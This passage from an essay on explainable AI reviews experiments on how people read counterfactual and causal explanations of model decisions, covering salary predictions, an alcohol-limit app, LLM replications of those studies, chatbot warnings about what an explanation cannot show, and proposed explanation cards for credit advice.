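The researchers also invented the explanations, and in every one, having the factor would have raised the predicted salary. Participants who read nine in a row could have guessed the experiment's purpose. A better test would include some explanations in which the factor lowered the prediction, to see whether recommendations fell as well.

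Some of the increase may have been reasonable. The researchers told the prediction-only group that they didn't know how important each factor was to the system, while people who received explanations learned that each factor was enough to change the prediction by itself. If plant owners earn more than otherwise similar people, that is slightly better evidence for an effect of plants than a simple correlation, though still poor evidence. Tešić and Hahn may therefore be too quick to call the whole change in belief unjustified.

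Salary is also a familiar subject. Tešić and Hahn expect explanations to have at least as much influence in unfamiliar areas, because explanations about salary raised recommendations even for factors that people thought were only weakly linked to it. That is plausible, but they didn't test it.

The result is harder to apply to loans. The prediction about Tom doesn't affect what his employer pays him, so changing the prediction wouldn't help him. But a lender's model decides who gets the money, so telling a refused applicant to save another $5,000 may be good advice, even if the adviser doesn't believe that savings help people repay. An experiment on loans would therefore need separate questions about the model's response to a changed entry, the applicant's chances of approval, and the chances of repayment.

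### Explanations with "if" and explanations with "because"

Psychologists have also compared counterfactual explanations with what they call causal ones. Warren and colleagues showed 127 people the decisions of a simulated app that judged whether drivers were over the legal alcohol limit. Participants predicted the app's decision in 40 cases, with feedback and an explanation after each, and then in 40 new cases without either. The table gives their accuracy over both parts and their ratings of the explanations and the app.

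| Group | Example | Correct predictions | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| counterfactual | John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 4 | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| causal | John is over the limit because he drank 4 units | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| no explanation | John is over the limit | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

People given counterfactual explanations predicted the app's decisions more accurately than people given no explanation (p = 0.003). The accuracy of people given causal explanations did not differ clearly from that of either group. The counterfactual group was much more satisfied and trusting than the causal group, but its predictions were at most slightly better.

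Celar and Byrne (2023), in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, found a similar pattern among 177 people, using the alcohol app and an invented app that judged whether chemicals were safe to handle. People rated counterfactual explanations as more helpful than causal ones (p < 0.001) but predicted the apps' decisions equally well with either kind (p = 0.71).

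In a second experiment, 173 people decided whether they themselves would drive or handle the chemical. Overall, counterfactual explanations brought their decisions closer to the app's, but the advantage depended on the app's verdict. Counterfactuals worked better when the app had judged people to be under the limit or chemicals to be safe, while "because" explanations worked better when it had judged people to be over the limit or chemicals to be unsafe. In both cases, the more effective explanation was the one that mentioned the bad outcome.

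Celar and Byrne then reversed all the apps' decisions and explanations, so that drinking less could put someone over the limit. When 184 people tried to predict these decisions, they were right 52% of the time for chemicals but only 42% for alcohol, worse than guessing. They seem to have relied on what they knew about alcohol instead of what they had seen the app do. Tom's advisers may have done the opposite and drawn conclusions about the world from a model.

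Later researchers have repeated some of this work with language models in place of people. Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, reran Celar and Byrne's first experiment with seven models, and the best two matched six of its nine statistical results. They acknowledge that the original study may have been in the models' training data. Kenny and colleagues adapted Warren and colleagues' experiment for 14 models, using artificial data so that the models couldn't rely on a known formula for blood alcohol. For eight of the models, as for the human groups, accuracy was highest with counterfactual explanations, lower with causal ones, and lowest with none. About two of the 14 would show that order by chance. These studies suggest that language models can predict some results of human experiments, but the studies don't measure whether people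 or language models mistake a claim about a model for one about the world.

The alcohol experiments can't reveal that mistake either. Drinking more does raise a person's blood alcohol, and the app used a standard blood alcohol formula to calculate its answers, so a participant who confused the app with the human body would usually still give the right answer.

The labels "counterfactual" and "causal" also don't determine whether counterfactual explanations are causal. In these experiments, a causal explanation is a sentence with "because" in it, and Baron would say the matching sentence with "if" identifies a cause too. Readers' beliefs don't determine this either. If all of Tom's advisers told him to buy an office plant, editing the plant entry would still change the prediction, and the plant would probably still have no effect on his salary. White and Garcez could still call the explanations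 shallow even if every reader understood them perfectly.

Misreading matters more to those who think explanations should guide action, because advice can fail if people misunderstand it. Readers do seem to want such guidance. *From Facts to Foils* (Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang, 2025) reports a study of automated homes and similar settings. The 17 participants tended to prefer causal explanations when they were short of time and counterfactual ones when they wanted to fix a problem.

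### Mistakes about the model, and better warnings

People can also misunderstand what a counterfactual explanation shows about the model itself. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about a model that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. All nine understood that they would have to make the suggested changes together, but seven also assumed that the inputs in the smallest set of changes had mattered most to the original score. The inputs in that set depend partly on how the search measures distance, so an input's inclusion is not a reliable sign of its importance.

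More information didn't reliably correct such mistakes. One participant kept treating the changed inputs as the important ones even after seeing a different explanation that measured importance directly. Xuan and colleagues concluded that people need to hear both why the first explanation can't answer their question and where to find the answer.

They tested this idea on 316 people, using two other kinds of explanation: scores for how much each input contributed, and curves showing how the output changes as one input varies. One group saw only an explanation. A second group could also question a chatbot that pointed out what the explanation couldn't show, and a third had a chatbot that also supplied the missing information. Everyone then answered ten questions without the chatbot. The correct answer to six of the questions was "cannot tell from this explanation".

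| Help available beforehand | Correct answers, contribution scores | Correct answers, curves |
|---|---|---|
| explanation only | 49.3% | 40.1% |
| chatbot that pointed out limits | 61.5% | 49.2% |
| chatbot that also supplied the missing information | 76.0% | 72.0% |

With contribution scores, people with a chatbot also did better on the questions that the explanation could answer. They may have learned to choose "cannot tell" more often, but that can't be the whole reason for their improvement. They also spent longer on the study, about 16 minutes on average compared with 10. The results support giving specific warnings, but Xuan and colleagues would need to repeat the test with counterfactual explanations to show that the method works there too.

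In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) propose a more detailed warning for counterfactual explanations. In their example, a bank refuses a 32-year-old with $4,000 in her account and suggests she increase her balance to $14,000. She may assume that having more than $14,000 would also be enough, and that the advice will still work when she has finished saving and is two years older. Either assumption can be false if the model is complicated.

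Their solution is a card that lists the conditions under which the advice remains valid. On one card, for a simple model trained on German credit data, the advice is to open a savings account and put 100 Deutschmarks in it. According to the card, any larger amount will also do, a new job or more dependants could change the decision, and the advice holds only if the applicant doesn't open a checking account. The card describes only the model's decision, so it would still need a note like Tešić and Hahn's. Without one, a reader could easily conclude that opening a checking account makes people worse at repaying their debts.
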